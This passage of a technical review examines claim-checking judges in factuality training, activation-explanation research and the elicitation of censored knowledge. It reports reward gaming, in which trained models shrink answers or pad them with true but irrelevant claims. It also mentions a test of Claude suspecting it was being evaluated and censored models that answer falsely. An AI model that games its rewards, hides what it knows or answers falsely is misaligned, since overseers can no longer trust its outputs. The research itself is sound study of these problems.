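| Checklist only | 67.8% | 42.4% | 95.0% |
| Checklist and truthfulness score | 68.1% | 55.2% | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness score only | 36.9% | 72.4% | 36.8% |

Rewarding only truthfulness produced by far the highest share of supported claims, but it nearly halved recall, and the judge of overall quality usually rated the answers poorly. The length penalty may have contributed, since it also discourages long answers. Using both parts of the reward, Li and colleagues raised the supported share by almost 12 points without losing recall.

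*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes models that avoided errors by giving very short or uninformative answers. Rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's didn't meaningfully increase the number of claims. The researchers also tried rewarding the number of claims directly, which raises the risk that the model will invent some.

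Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, measured a different kind of gaming. At Meta, they trained Llama 3.1 8B with a faster version of VERISCORE as the judge. If F is the number of supported claims and T the total, the reward was

The reward for a new answer is F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F), plus μ if another model prefers the new answer to the original model's.

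The first part rewards precision, the second detail, and the third relevance and general quality. The researchers switched parts off by setting λ or μ to zero. In the final tests, GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's:

| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Answers GPT-4o preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
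| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the best factual scores wrote the answers that GPT-4o judged worst. It had learned to add general statements that were true but less relevant. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding relevance largely fixed this, though the problem returned when the reward gave too much weight to detail.

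With the precision reward alone, answers had fewer claims (about 40 instead of 46), but more of them were supported. The "+ 1" in the denominator may have helped, because it favours answers with more claims when precision is the same. One supported claim earns only 1/2, while nine earn 9/10. The researchers also report that models trained only for factual accuracy can learn to write much shorter, less detailed answers.

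The final tests used different judge models from those used in training, which makes it less likely that the model had just learned one judge's quirks. But both stages used the VERISCORE method, and no humans checked the results.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five training methods, including Meta's. They couldn't fully reproduce the published results of any of them. When they trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each method and tested the results in the same way, no method gave a substantial improvement. These runs were often shorter than the originals. The run for Meta's method, for example, used a tenth of the published training steps, so its weak result doesn't show that the original gains were false.

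The clearest case of a model saying less came from FAITH, a method that rewards short answers matching a known correct one. Asked for biographies, the trained model often wrote a single short sentence or less, averaging 0.6 claims per answer instead of 27.6. It still had the highest share of supported claims in the comparison, at 37.4%, so that share means little without the number of claims. On another set of questions, its share was 10.1% if answers without claims counted as zero and 78.1% if they were left out.

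Amatya and colleagues also found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies from the Meta method, and its reward rose with the number of such claims. That rate was at the low end of the range for the methods that gave long answers (36% to 46%), so it isn't clear that the training caused these claims. Two of the researchers also checked the model that labelled claims as irrelevant and found that it was wrong about nearly half of those it removed.

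The same check covered the judge's verdicts on 300 claims. Where both people agreed, VERISCORE was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If those figures held for all the biographies, a measured share of 35% supported claims would mean a true share of about 57%. Rewards based on such verdicts would often penalize a model for claims that the evidence supports.

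The choice of reference also had a large effect. When Amatya and colleagues checked the long biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the supported share fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. Some of the claims that lost support must be true but missing from Wikipedia, so a model trained with that reference would learn to omit them.

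### Checking explanations of a model's activations

Researchers who study how language models work internally can use claim checks to find invented statements in automatically generated explanations. A language model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers called *activations*. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for translating these into English. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a written explanation, and another copy, the reconstructor, produces a reconstruction of the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is accurate.

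This reward doesn't require the explanation to be true. Anthropic found that explanations sometimes include invented details about the text the model was reading. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. A verify-claim check can catch such errors by checking the explanation's claims against the model's input.

In an informal replication in July 2026 with Qwen 3.6 27B, a language model judge found that the input didn't support about 90% of the specific claims in the explanations, such as names, numbers and quotations. Replacing these details with others of the same kind made the reconstruction of the activation much worse, while rewriting the general topics and style had a smaller effect. So the details carried information about the activation even though most of them were wrong. Adding a reward for details that appear in the input raised their share from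 12% to 42% without harming the reconstruction. But the reward counted only exact matches, so an explanation could name the right person and still be wrong about what they did.

With so few supported claims, the judge's specificity matters a lot. If the input supports 10% of the claims, a judge with VeriTrail's error rates on the book claims would accept 36% of them, and only about a quarter of those it accepted would be supported.

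An unsupported claim about the input can still be accurate about the model. Suppose a model reads the text about the Harrow Bridge, and the explanation of its activation mentions flood damage. A strict judge should reject this, but the model may have inferred it, as many readers would, and the explanation would then describe the model's state correctly. The same is true if the model misreads the text or is predicting what comes next. There are four possibilities:

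| | The input supports the claim | The input doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The activation contains the information** | Correct about both | The model has inferred, misread or predicted something |
| **The activation doesn't contain it** | The verbalizer made a lucky guess about the text | The verbalizer invented it |

A judge that sees only the input can tell the columns apart but not the rows. This matters most for claims that interest safety researchers. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, explanations suggested that Claude suspected a test 16% of the time, although it never wrote that it did. A judge can't confirm or refute such a claim from the input, so Anthropic looks for themes that recur across explanations and tries to confirm them by independent methods. A high rate of invented details about the input is still a reason for caution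 about these claims, because the same verbalizer writes both kinds.

### Looking for known facts in an answer

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese models that often refuse to answer questions about topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, or answer them falsely. It reverses the check to find out what a model has learned but doesn't reveal, using known facts as the claims and the model's answer as the reference.

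To collect the facts, they had GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't censor these topics, answer each of 90 questions 20 times. They split the answers into single facts, removed duplicates, and kept those that appeared at least three times and passed a check by Gemini 3 Flash. This left more than 1,500 facts. For a question about symbols used to remember the protests, the facts included candles and the image of Tank Man.

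Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each answer from a censored model mentioned a fact, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers counted a fact as revealed if, among ten answers to the same question, more mentioned it than contradicted it.

By this measure, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's answers included 26% of the facts before it was trained on examples of honesty and 73% afterward. The examples had nothing to do with the censored topics, so the model must have learned the facts before this training.

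The judge's errors could affect both percentages. A judge that misses reworded facts, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it checked AI assistants, would make the model seem to know less than it does. Combining answers has the opposite effect, because one mistaken "mentioned" is enough to count a fact that no answer contradicts. If the judge wrongly found a fact in 5% of the answers that lack it, it would have about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent answers. Both percentages come from ten answers per question, so these false matches alone are unlikely to explain the 47-point gap. They could explain part of it if the honest answers are longer or closer to the topic, because those answers would give the judge more chances for a false match.
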